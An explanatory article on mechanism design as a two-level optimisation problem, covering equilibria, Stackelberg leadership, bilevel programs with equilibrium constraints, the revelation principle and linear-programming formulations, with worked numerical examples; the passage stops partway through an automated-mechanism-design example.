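# Why a Mechanism Designer Faces a Two-Level Problem: Optimising Over Rules When Agents Respond in Equilibrium

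## What are a game, an equilibrium and a mechanism?

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies how to choose rules for people who will then act in their own interest. The person or institution choosing the rules is called the designer, and might be a seller setting up an auction, a legislature writing a tax, an employer drafting a contract or a city planning its roads. The people who observe the rules and decide what to do are called agents. The designer cares about the result but does not control the actions that produce it. To choose well, the designer therefore has to predict how the agents will behave under each available set of rules, and game theory models that behaviour as an equilibrium.

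### Games and equilibria

A game is a formal model of an interaction in which each party's result depends on what the others do. It lists the players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for every combination of actions, where a payoff is a number measuring how much a player likes the result. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, an encyclopedia article, use a service contract as a running example. An internet provider chooses High or Low quality, and a customer, without seeing that choice, buys or doesn't. High quality costs the provider more, and the two sides cannot write quality into the contract in a form that anyone could verify. These are the payoffs, with the provider's first:

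| | Buy | Don't buy |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Low | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do. The provider's best response is Low whether the customer buys (3 rather than 2) or stays away (1 rather than 0). The customer's best response is to buy if quality is High and to stay away if it is Low. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to everyone else's, so no player can gain by changing only their own action. The only Nash equilibrium in the table is Low quality and no purchase. Both sides get 1 there, although both would get 2 from High quality and a purchase.

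Now suppose the contract gains a clause that lets the customer cancel if the service is poor. The provider's payoff from selling Low quality drops from 3 to 1, and the other payoffs stay the same. High is now the provider's best response to a customer who buys, so (High, buy) becomes an equilibrium without anyone ordering the provider to do better work. But (Low, don't buy) is still an equilibrium, so the clause doesn't guarantee the better result.

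Some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise between actions. In another of Turocy and von Stengel's examples, a software vendor can inspect a customer who may be breaking the licence. If the customer cheats undetected, the customer gains 10 and the vendor loses 10. If the vendor inspects, it loses 1 when the customer is honest and 6 when the customer is cheating, and a customer caught cheating loses 90. In equilibrium the vendor inspects with probability 0.1, so the customer's average gain from cheating is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as from complying. The customer cheats with probability 0.2, so the vendor loses 2 on average whether or not it inspects.

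Roughly doubling the penalty, so that a caught cheat loses 190, leaves the equilibrium cheating rate at 0.2, because that rate depends on the vendor's payoffs, which have not changed. The vendor inspects half as often instead. Anyone who chose the penalty by looking only at the customer would wrongly expect less cheating.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof matches each combination of strategies with the combinations that "counter" it, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies in the original. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. The proof does not show how to find it. Nash also noted that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum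 game give the players the same expected payoffs, but that this need not hold in other games.

### Private information and mediators

Everyone knows everyone's payoffs in the contract and the inspection game, but people in an auction or a negotiation usually don't know each other's. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), a lay account of that year's economics award for mechanism design, gives the example of a piano sale. The piano is worth x to Erika, who owns it, and y to Peter, who might buy it. Each knows only their own value. A privately known fact like this is called a player's type.

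When players have types, a strategy is a plan that gives an action for every type the player might have. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of plans in which each type of each player maximises expected payoff, given the other players' plans and the probabilities of their types. The concept dates from John Harsanyi's work of 1967–68.

Suppose Erika and Peter use a double auction. They name prices simultaneously, and if Peter's is higher, he buys the piano at the price halfway between. If both bid honestly, a sale happens whenever y exceeds x, which is exactly when it makes the pair better off. But honest bidding is not an equilibrium. By bidding slightly above x, Erika loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a better price on all the rest. Peter similarly gains by bidding slightly below y.

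If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which Erika bids 2x/3 + 1/4 and Peter bids 2y/3 + 1/12, so they trade only when y exceeds x by at least 1/4. They miss 7/16 of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable ones, so the pair still collects 27/32 of the possible gains, about 84 per cent.

Players can also coordinate through a mediator, who draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player only which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player is willing to follow the recommendation, provided that the others follow theirs. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green infers that the cross traffic sees red and does best to go, while a driver who sees red does best to stop. *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, which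 credits the concept to Robert Aumann (1974), states the condition separately for each action that the mediator might recommend, because the recommendation carries information about what the others are about to do. Given that recommendation, obeying must give the player at least as high an expected payoff as any other action. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws each player's action independently.

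### Mechanisms and designers

A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' actions into an outcome and payments. The double auction, for example, uses two bids to determine who owns the piano and at what price. This definition builds on the work of the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Participants may send false messages, so, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains, comparing mechanisms means comparing the equilibria of the games they create. To pick the best mechanism, an analyst needs a set of feasible mechanisms, a goal, and a kind of equilibrium with which to predict behaviour.

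The design θ is the rule, or the list of rule parameters, that the designer picks from the allowed set. The play s is the agents' strategies in the game that θ creates, and the equilibrium set E(θ) contains every play that is an equilibrium of that game. In the service contract, θ has two possible values, with and without the cancellation clause. Ignoring randomised play, E(θ) has one element without the clause and two with it. The designer's objective W(θ, s) measures how good the result is for the designer under design θ and play s.

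The designer need not be benevolent, and the best rule for selling the piano depends on the designer's objective. Suppose Erika replaces the double auction with a take-it-or-leave-it price. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, her best price is (1 + x)/2, where x is her own value, and the pair's total gain, averaged over all the values the two might have, is 1/8. The double auction, in the equilibrium described above, raises that average to 9/64, and Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading rule with voluntary participation can raise it further. A designer who wants the largest total gain would therefore choose the double auction. Erika would rather name the price, because her own average gain is then 1/12, compared with 9/128 in the double auction.

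### Moving first

The designer acts before the agents do. The simplest model of the value of acting first is a market with two firms, which the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed in 1934. The firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing.

When the firms choose at the same time, a firm that makes r while its rival makes q earns r(12 − q − r). Its best response is the r that makes this largest, which is r = (12 − q)/2. In equilibrium both firms must be playing their best responses, and this happens only when each makes 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

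Now let one firm, the leader, choose first, and let the other, the follower, see the choice before replying. The follower's problem is the same as before, so its reply to q is (12 − q)/2. The leader can work this out in advance. Total output will be q + (12 − q)/2, the price will be (12 − q)/2, and the leader's profit will be q(12 − q)/2. A few values show where the maximum lies:

| Leader makes | Follower replies | Price | Leader earns | Follower earns |
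|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |

The leader makes 6 units and earns 18, and the follower makes 3 and earns 9. If the intercept is T instead of 12 and each unit costs c, the leader makes (T − c)/2 and the follower makes (T − c)/4, according to lecture slides from the University of Pisa's *Algorithmic game theory* (2025).

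This way of solving the game is called backward induction. We find the best choice at the last move for every situation that could arise there, treat those choices as settled, and then step back to the move before. In the service contract, the outcome changes even without a cancellation clause if the provider sets the quality first and the customer sees it before deciding whether to buy. The customer will buy High and refuse Low, so the provider gets a payoff of 2 from High and 1 from Low, and picks High. The payoffs are the same as in the original table, and only the order of moves and the customer's information have changed.

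Backward induction also rules out some Nash equilibria. Suppose the follower in the duopoly announces that it will make 4 units whatever the leader does. If the leader believes this, its best response is to make 4 as well, and the plans form a Nash equilibrium because neither firm gains by changing its own. But the follower would have no reason to carry out its threat if the leader made 6, since making 4 units would earn it 4 × 2 = 8, while its normal reply of 3 units would earn it 9. A leader who reasons backward therefore ignores the threat. Turocy and von Stengel note that when the last mover is exactly indifferent between two actions, backward induction doesn't determine which one to expect, and the earlier mover's payoff may depend on which is chosen.

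The leader's advantage depends on being unable to change its output later, as well as on moving first. Once the follower has chosen 3 units, the leader would like to cut its own output from 6 units to 4.5, which would raise its profit to 20.25. If it could do so, the follower would anticipate the cut and would not choose 3. The only pair of outputs that neither firm wants to revise is 4 and 4, where the leader again earns 16, which is 2 less than it earns when it is committed to 6 units.

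For a designer, commitment is the ability to fix the rules so that they cannot change after the agents act. Osborne (2017) says in *ECO316*, a University of Toronto lecture, that more options are always better for an isolated decision-maker, leaving aside the effort of deciding. But when other players are watching, giving up an option through commitment can help. Full commitment is an idealisation, and *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies leaders who can only partly bind themselves.

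A mechanism designer is a leader in this sense, but usually faces several agents who respond to one another as well as to the rules. Stackelberg's leader faces a single follower and can predict the reply by solving one maximisation problem. For the designer, the last stage of the backward induction is itself a game, so the designer has to anticipate an equilibrium.

### Where the framing came from

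Researchers in two fields arrived at this structure separately. In economics, the early work prompted by Hurwicz's 1960 definition studied how much communication and computation different mechanisms need, but left out incentives. In a 1972 paper, Hurwicz added incentives by studying when it is in participants' own interest to report their private information truthfully. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the theory became relevant to a wide range of applications only after that step.

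The other line of work comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics. *A Gentle and Incomplete Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Schmidt and Beck, 2021) traces it from Stackelberg's leader and follower to *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints* (Bracken and McGill, 1973). Bracken and McGill were analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Virginia who wanted to find the cheapest mix of weapons for a military task. Their paper sets out a class of problems in which a planner's constraints contain further optimisation problems, "including certain types of games". Later authors called these problems bilevel programs and kept Stackelberg's terms "leader" and "follower". In one of Schmidt and Beck's examples, the leader is an agency that sets motorway tolls to raise revenue, and the followers are drivers, who see the tolls and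 then choose the routes that cost them least.

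## How does looking ahead to equilibrium play turn design into an optimisation problem?

Stackelberg's leader could replace the follower's choice with a formula, (12 − q)/2, and then solve an ordinary maximisation problem over q. A designer who faces several agents can try the same approach, using the equilibrium of the agents' game in place of the formula. Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012), in *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, model this as a two-stage game. The designer picks θ from an allowed set Θ, then the agents all see θ and act simultaneously.

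### The designer's program

A designer who reasons backward expects only equilibrium play to follow from θ, so a pair (θ, s) is a possible result only if s belongs to E(θ). The designer picks the best of the possible pairs:

maximise W(θ, s) over θ and s, subject to θ ∈ Θ and s ∈ E(θ).

When the agents have types, W is an average over their possible types, because the designer knows how likely each type is but not which types the agents have.

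The condition s ∈ E(θ) is short, but it stands for a long list of inequalities. For every agent i, and every other strategy r that agent i could use, it requires

uᵢ(θ, sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(θ, r, s₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is the agent's expected payoff and s₋ᵢ is what everyone else does. So each agent's own maximisation problem sits inside the designer's constraints, and none of these problems can be solved alone, since each agent's best strategy depends on the others'. The designer's choice of θ is the outer problem, and the agents' equilibrium problem for a fixed θ is the inner problem.

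With a single agent, the inner problem is one optimisation, and the whole problem is a bilevel program of the kind Bracken and McGill set out. With several agents, the inner problem is an equilibrium problem, and the whole is usually called a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints (MPEC). *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues) puts the design of incentives such as tolls and carbon taxes into this form. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for auctions in which bidders have a reason not to bid their true values, such as the first-price auctions common in online advertising.

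If every design has exactly one equilibrium, s(θ), the play drops out of the list of variables:

maximise W(θ, s(θ)) over θ ∈ Θ.

Wang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization*, calls this the implicit form. It has the form of an ordinary optimisation problem, but it is still difficult because evaluating s(θ) usually means solving a game. If a design has several equilibria, the first version of the program optimistically assumes that the agents play the one that is best for the designer. Vorobeychik and colleagues evaluate each design at one equilibrium. They note that the usual justification is that the designer can suggest that equilibrium to the agents, none of whom would then gain by departing from it.

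### An auction between two people who disagree

One of their examples is small enough to solve by hand. Two people have to choose between two options, and each prefers a different one, so a vote would end in a tie. Instead, each submits a bid. The higher bidder gets their preferred option and compensates the other person with h times the winning bid plus k times the losing bid. The designer chooses h and k, each between 0 and 1 and not both zero, so θ is the pair (h, k).

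Each person's type t is what getting their way is worth to them, and types are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's utility is t minus the payment, and the loser's is the payment. Suppose the designer cares about fairness and wants to minimise the gap between the winner's and the loser's expected utility.

The inner problem comes first. Suppose one person bids according to some increasing rule s, and the other, whose type is t, considers bidding as a person of type z would. That bid wins with probability z. Raising z slightly wins a few extra contests, all against rivals of type close to z. In each of them the bidder gains t, pays (h + k)s(z), and gives up the (h + k)s(z) that losing would have brought in. Raising z also raises the bid itself, at the rate s′(z). Each unit of that increase costs the bidder h after a win, which has probability z, and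 brings in k after a loss, which has probability 1 − z. For the rule s to be an equilibrium, these effects must balance at z = t:

t − 2(h + k)s(t) + s′(t)[k(1 − t) − ht] = 0.

A straight line solves this equation, and it is the equilibrium that Vorobeychik and colleagues give:

s(t) = t/(3(h + k)) + k/(6(h + k)²).

Now the outer problem. The higher type wins, and the higher of two types averages 2/3. Putting the equilibrium bids into the payment rule gives an average payment of (4h + 5k)/(18(h + k)). The loser receives this amount and the winner keeps 2/3 minus it, so the gap is

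(2h + k)/(9(h + k)).

The designer now has a function of two numbers, h and k, in place of a game. Only the ratio of h to k matters, because doubling both numbers cuts every bid in half and leaves every payment unchanged. The gap is largest, at 2/9, when k = 0, and smallest, at 1/9, when h = 0 and k is positive.

This happens because the two parts of the payment affect bidding differently. If the winner pays a share of their own bid, bidding more means paying more after a win, so bids fall. If the winner pays a share of the loser's bid, a higher bid doesn't change what the bidder pays after a win, but it increases their compensation after a loss. With h = 0 and k = 1, even a person of type 0, who gains nothing from winning, bids 1/6. The average payment rises from 4/18 to 5/18, and the gap shrinks by twice that increase.

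A designer with a different objective would face the same games but might choose the opposite design. For instance, a designer who wants to maximise the winner's expected utility should set k = 0, which gives the winner 4/9 on average.

### The error of holding play fixed

Suppose the auction currently runs with h = 1/3 and k = 0. The equilibrium bid is then s(t) = t, so people bid what winning is worth to them. Vorobeychik and colleagues prove that this is the only design in the family with that property. The winning bid averages 2/3 and the winner pays a third of it, so the average payment is 2/9. On average, the winner ends up with 4/9 and the loser with 2/9.

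The designer wants to close the gap and has many past bids to study. If those bids did not change, a new value of h would produce an average payment of 2h/3 and a gap of 2/3 − 4h/3. The gap is zero at h = 1/2, so the designer moves to (1/2, 0) and expects winners and losers to do equally well.

But bidders change their bids in response to the rule. The equilibrium bid at (1/2, 0) is 2t/3, a third lower than before. The winner now pays half of a bid that averages 4/9, so the average payment and the gap are both still 2/9. No other value of h would have worked either, because when k = 0 the winner's equilibrium payment is a third of the winner's type, whatever h is.

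| h | k | Equilibrium bid | Average payment | Gap predicted from truthful bids | Gap in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | t | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 2t/3 | 2/9 | 0 | 2/9 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 4t/9 + 4/27 | 7/27 | 0 | 4/27 |
| 0 | 1 | t/3 + 1/6 | 5/18 | 0 | 1/9 |

A designer who predicts from the old bids will forecast a gap of zero for every design with 2h + k = 1, and so can't choose among those designs. One of them, (0, 1), is optimal. A designer who ignored the change in bidding could choose it by luck, but the forecast of a zero gap would still be wrong. More data on the old bids wouldn't help, because people made those bids under different rules.

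### The direct effect and the effect through play

Calculus separates what this designer counted from what the designer left out. If each design has one equilibrium, and it changes smoothly with the design, then

dW/dθ = ∂W/∂θ + (∂W/∂s)(ds/dθ).

The first term is the direct effect, the change in the designer's objective if the agents kept playing as before. The second is the effect through play, which is the agents' response to the design, ds/dθ, multiplied by the effect of that response on the designer's objective. Liu and colleagues and Ho and colleagues both build their methods on this formula. With many agents, ds/dθ takes the most computation.

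In the auction at (1/3, 0), the direct effect of raising h is to cut the gap at a rate of 4/3 per unit of h. But the equilibrium bid is t/(3h), so raising h also lowers the bid's slope in t, at a rate of 3 per unit of h. Each unit lost from the slope adds 4/9 to the gap, so the effect through play is 3 × 4/9 = 4/3, which exactly cancels the direct effect. Raising k does shrink the gap. Its direct effect is −2/3 and its effect through play is +1/3, so the gap shrinks at half the rate it would if bids stayed fixed. Once k is positive, raising h would narrow the gap if bids stayed fixed, but in equilibrium it widens the gap.

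The duopoly has the same two terms. If the follower's output stays fixed at r, the leader's profit, q(12 − q − r), changes with q at the rate 12 − 2q − r. But the follower cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit the leader makes, which limits the fall in price and adds q/2 to that rate. When each firm makes 4 units, the direct effect is zero, so a firm that takes its rival's output as given stops there. The effect through the follower's play is +2, so a leader produces more. It stops at 6 units, where the two effects are −3 and +3.

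The second term vanishes if the agents don't react to the design. It also vanishes if they all share the designer's objective, because their own choices have then already brought W to a point where small changes in play have no first-order effect on it. Most design problems meet neither condition.

### Why the equilibrium is a constraint and not a choice

Although the program lists s next to θ under "maximise", the designer cannot choose s freely. Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, explains that the leader can choose the follower's reaction only from among those that are optimal for the follower. If only one is optimal, the leader has no choice of reaction. Salas also offers a reading in which the program is not really a game but only the leader's problem, and the inner problem is the leader's model of how the follower will react. Engineers solve problems of this form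 too. In Wang's examples from structural mechanics, the designer picks the volumes of the bars, and physics determines the displacements, even though they are also variables in the program.

In an ordinary optimisation problem, one decision-maker sets every variable. Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2026), in *Linear and Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization*, give the example of a single dispatcher who controls a whole gas network. Deleting s ∈ E(θ) from the designer's program would produce what they call the single-level relaxation, in which the designer sets the agents' actions as well as the rules. In the auction, the designer could then order truthful bids at h = 1/2 and bring the gap to zero. The relaxation is still useful as a bound, because no design can do better than its optimum.

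A leader who acts on the relaxation's answer can do badly. In one of Beck and colleagues' examples, the leader chooses x and wants x + 6y to be small, while the follower chooses y and wants y to be large. If we ignore what the follower wants, the best pair is x = 3 and y = 0, which gives a value of 3. But a follower who sees x = 3 will choose y = 3, the most that the constraints allow, and the leader ends up with 21. The best pair that the follower will go along with is x = 3/7 and y = 6/7, which gives 39/7, or about 5.6.

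In ordinary optimisation, tightening a constraint that has slack at the optimum changes nothing, as long as the optimum remains feasible. The equilibrium constraint also breaks this rule, as a counterexample from Beck and colleagues shows. The leader minimises x, subject to x ≥ 0 and y ≥ x/2 + 1. The follower minimises y, subject to y ≥ 2x − 2 and y ≥ 1/2. The smallest x the leader can choose is 2, where the follower picks y = 2. Raising the follower's lower bound from 1/2 to 1 doesn't affect its choice at x = 2, but the follower now answers x = 0 with y = 1. This meets the leader's requirement, so the optimum moves to x = 0.

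Charles Macal and Arthur Hurter reported this property in 1997. Dempe and Lohse (2011), in *Dependence of Bilevel Programming on Irrelevant Data*, show that after such a change the old solution may not even be the best among its close neighbours. For a designer, this means that a minimum wage or a safety standard can affect which rules are best even if nobody is at the limit under the current rules, because it changes what people would do under the alternatives.

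The effect of a constraint also depends on whether it applies to the leader or the follower. In another of Beck and colleagues' examples, the leader picks x between 0 and 2 and wants y to be low. The follower makes y as large as possible, subject to y ≤ 1 + x and y ≤ 3 − x. The lowest y the leader can achieve is 1. Suppose the leader is a regulator and the follower is a factory whose emissions are y. If the regulator has to choose x so that y ≤ 1/2, no x works. If the law puts the same limit on the factory, the factory emits 1/2 whatever x is.

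The problem also differs in the shape of its feasible set. Many standard methods need this set to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two allowed points is also allowed. Wang points out that pairs of designs and equilibria usually don't form a convex set, even when each inner problem is convex. In the auction with k = 0, for example, the pairs (h = 1/3, bid t) and (h = 1, bid t/3) are both allowed. The point halfway between them, h = 2/3 with a bid of 2t/3, is not allowed because the equilibrium bid at h = 2/3 is t/2.

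### How this differs from simultaneous play

In the single-level relaxation, the designer controls the agents. In simultaneous play, the designer has less power than a leader because the designer takes the agents' behaviour as given, just as they take the rules as given. Salas notes that removing the constraint that ties the leader to the follower's reactions leaves an ordinary equilibrium problem between the two. By Salas's formulas, the leader in a duopoly earns one eighth more than in simultaneous play, for any linear demand curve and any common unit cost.

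In simultaneous play, the design has to be a best response to the agents' strategies. An optimal design chosen in advance usually isn't one. In the auction with h = 0 and k = 1, for example, people bid t/3 + 1/6. Once the bids are in, the designer could close the gap by raising h to 1/7. Bidders who expected this would bid differently, and the designer's best response would have to be worked out again from the new bids.

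The process settles only at h = k = 1, the upper limit for both. The equilibrium gap is positive under every design, so a designer who takes the bids as given always wants the winner to pay more and raises h and k until they reach that limit. Bidders who expect these values bid t/6 + 1/24, and the gap is 1/6. A designer who can commit to h = 0 before the bidding gets a gap of 1/9 instead.

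## When can the equilibrium condition be replaced by simple inequalities?

In the auction between two people who disagree, the designer could remove the agents' play from the problem because the equilibrium bid had a formula. Most games have no such formula, but a designer who can choose any rules does not need one. For any set of rules and any equilibrium of the resulting game, another set of rules gives every type the same result when the agents report their types honestly. Economists call this the revelation principle.

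### The revelation principle

Take any mechanism and any equilibrium s of its game, in which agent i takes the action sᵢ(tᵢ) when their type is tᵢ. The action may be a bid, a lie or a complete plan for a negotiation. The lecture notes in Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) construct the honest version like this:

1. Every agent privately reports a type, which may be false.
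2. The designer works out the action that each reported type would have taken in the old game.
3. The designer runs the old mechanism on those actions and enforces its outcome and payments.

If everyone is honest, each combination of types leads to the same result as before. Honesty is also an equilibrium. Suppose the others are honest, and agent i, whose true type is tᵢ, reports r. The designer then plays sᵢ(r) on the agent's behalf, against the others' usual strategies. But the agent could have played sᵢ(r) in the old game too, and since s was an equilibrium, would have gained nothing by it. So the agent gains nothing by reporting r now.

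For example, suppose the highest bidder in an auction wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. A bidder does best to bid half of what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do. In the honest version, bidders report their values, and the designer halves the reports and runs the auction. The doubling and halving cancel, so the winner pays the second-highest reported value, as in an ordinary second-price auction.

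The construction reproduces bad results as well as good ones. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes a seller who values an object at 0 or 80 dollars and a buyer who values it at 20 or 100, with all four combinations equally likely. A mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller with value 0 expects 30 dollars from telling the truth and 45 from claiming 80, so honesty is not an equilibrium. In one equilibrium, the seller always claims 80 and the buyer is honest, so they trade at 90 dollars whenever the buyer's value is 100. A mediator who ignores the seller's report and proposes a price of 90 gets the same result with honest reports.

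In a direct mechanism, agents only report their types. The mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, several researchers independently extended it to Bayes-Nash equilibrium by the early 1980s, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form.

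### What remains of the two-level problem

The designer's program has two unknowns, the design θ and the play s, linked by the condition s ∈ E(θ). The revelation principle lets the designer consider only direct mechanisms in which agents report their types truthfully. The play is then known in advance, so the equilibrium condition becomes a condition on the rules alone.

If each agent has finitely many types, we can write a direct mechanism as a table. For every combination of reports t, the table contains the probability x(o | t) of each outcome o and the expected payment mᵢ(t) from each agent i. Let vᵢ(tᵢ, o) be the value of outcome o to agent i when their type is tᵢ. If this agent reports r and the others are honest, the agent's expected payoff is

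Uᵢ(r | tᵢ) = Σ Pr(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) [Σₒ x(o | r, t₋ᵢ) vᵢ(tᵢ, o) − mᵢ(r, t₋ᵢ)],

where the outer sum runs over the other agents' possible types, t₋ᵢ. The designer maximises the expected value of W subject to three sets of conditions:

- Incentive constraints: Uᵢ(tᵢ | tᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(r | tᵢ) for every agent i, true type tᵢ and false report r.
- Participation constraints: Uᵢ(tᵢ | tᵢ) ≥ 0 for every agent and type, if staying out is worth 0.
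- Probability constraints: for every combination of reports, the numbers x(o | t) are at least 0 and add up to 1.

The values and the probabilities of the types are known numbers. The unknowns x and m are only multiplied by known numbers and added up, so every constraint is linear. If the objective is also linear, as revenue and total welfare are, the designer has a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Linearity depends partly on the choice of variables. If the designer used the price paid when a sale happens, the constraints would contain the product of two unknowns, that price and the probability of a sale. Myerson points out that treating this product as a single variable makes the constraints linear.

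There are also far fewer inequalities than strategies. An agent with ten types has 10¹⁰ ways of assigning a report to each type. But each type can choose its best report separately, so it is enough to check that none of the ten types gains by reporting one of the other nine, which takes 90 incentive constraints per agent.

### A seller and one buyer

Suppose a seller has one item, which is worthless to the seller and worth 1 or 3 to the only buyer, with equal chance. The seller could name a price, haggle, sell lottery tickets for the item or offer a menu of all these. Instead of analysing each procedure, we can choose four numbers. A buyer who reports a value of 1 gets the item with probability q₁ and pays m₁ on average, and a buyer who reports 3 gets it with probability q₃ and pays m₃. The seller maximises (m₁ + m₃)/2 subject to

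- q₁ − m₁ ≥ 0 and 3q₃ − m₃ ≥ 0, so that both types participate;
- 3q₃ − m₃ ≥ 3q₁ − m₁, so that the high type doesn't claim to be low;
- q₁ − m₁ ≥ q₃ − m₃, so that the low type doesn't claim to be high;
- q₁ and q₃ between 0 and 1.

The low type's participation constraint gives m₁ ≤ q₁. Putting this into the high type's incentive constraint gives m₃ ≤ 3q₃ − 2q₁. Revenue is therefore at most (3q₃ − q₁)/2, which is largest at q₃ = 1 and q₁ = 0. The payments m₃ = 3 and m₁ = 0 reach this bound and satisfy the other constraints. So the seller should charge 3, which sells only to the high type and earns 1.5 on average.

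Selling to the low type too would bring in 1 from that type, but a high type could then claim to be low, so the seller would have to cut the high type's price by 2. When the two types are equally likely, the seller loses more from the price cut than the extra sale earns. If the high type had probability p, revenue would be 3p + q₁(1 − 3p), so selling to the low type raises revenue only when p is below 1/3. A seller who could see the buyer's value would earn 2 on average, which is 0.5 more than the incentive constraints allow.

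By the revelation principle, 1.5 is a limit on every procedure with voluntary participation, however much haggling it allows. Myerson gets a similar bound for the seller with value 0 or 80. He first considers plans that treat the two sides alike. A buyer with value 100 is keen to trade, as is a seller with value 0, and two keen traders always trade at 50. If only one trader is keen, they trade with probability q, and the keen one makes a profit of y if they do. The reluctant trader participates only if y ≤ 20, and a keen trader is honest only if q ≤ 25/(50 − y). The best such plan therefore has y = 20 and q = 5/6. Under this plan, a worthwhile trade fails to happen with probability 1/12, and Myerson shows that no equilibrium of any mediation plan does better.

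### Hidden actions

The agents in these examples have private information, but the mechanism controls everything that happens after they report it. In many organisations, people also take actions that nobody can monitor. Myerson treated both problems together in a 1982 paper on what he called the generalised principal-agent problem. *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) summarises his set-up. The designer, whom this literature calls the principal, can commit to decisions and communicate with the agents at no cost. There are finitely many types and actions. The agents secretly report their types to the principal, who then chooses an action and privately recommends an action to each agent.

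An agent can now lie, disobey, or do both, so the proof of the revelation principle needs one more step. The mediator first computes the lies the agents would have told in the old mechanism and the messages they would have received in reply. It then computes what each agent would have done next and recommends that action. Any agent who gained by disobeying would also have gained by departing from their equilibrium strategy in the old game.

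The unknowns are now the probabilities π(d | t) of each combination d of decisions and recommendations, given the reports t. For each true type, an agent must do at least as well by being honest and obedient as by making any false report and then reacting to the recommendations in any way. These inequalities are linear in π, so the problem is still a linear program.

If nobody has private information, only the obedience constraints remain, and they are exactly the conditions for a correlated equilibrium. *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* works through an example based on one of Aumann's:

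| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

The Nash equilibria are (Up, Left), (Down, Right) and a randomised one that gives each player an average payoff of 2.5. Suppose the designer wants to maximise the total payoff and never recommends (Up, Right). Let a be the probability of recommending (Down, Left), b that of (Down, Right) and c that of (Up, Left). The row player obeys "Down" if 4a + b ≥ 5a, so b must be at least a. The column player obeys "Left" if c + 4a ≥ 5a, so c must be at least a. The total payoff is 6 + 2a, and a can't exceed 1/3 because the three probabilities add up to 1. Setting all three to 1/3 gives each player an average payoff of 10/3, or about 3.33.

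Myerson's lecture applies the same method to a manager's effort. A project costs investors 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 1/2 if the manager works diligently. If the manager abuses the position, it succeeds with probability 1/4 and the manager privately gains 30. The manager has assets A, below 60, which the investors keep if the project fails, and receives w if it succeeds. Diligence pays if

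w/2 − A/2 ≥ 30 + w/4 − 3A/4,

which simplifies to w ≥ 120 − A. At the lowest such wage, the investors' expected profit is A − 40. They will therefore back only a manager who can put up at least 40. If they could observe the manager's effort, they would earn 20 whatever the manager's wealth.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, later relaxed the assumption that the principal has finitely many actions. The principal can choose from any closed convex set, provided that the principal's payoff is concave in this choice, the agent's payoff is linear in it, and the agent's types and actions remain finite. The problem becomes a convex program, which computers can still solve efficiently. When no exact optimum exists, their algorithm finds a mechanism whose value is as close to the best achievable as the user wants.

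Few two-level problems simplify this far. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints* that the general class is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This is true even when the designer's objective is linear and the inner problem is a linear program.

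### Automated mechanism design

If the best mechanism is the solution of a linear program, a computer can design one for each new situation. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed this approach in 2002 and called it automated mechanism design. The user supplies the possible outcomes, the agents' types with their probabilities and values, and an objective. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002), they proved that the problem's difficulty depends on whether the mechanism may randomise.

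One of their examples has three outcomes and two agents. Agent 1 is equally likely to be type A or type B, and agent 2 has only one type.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, type A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1, type B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

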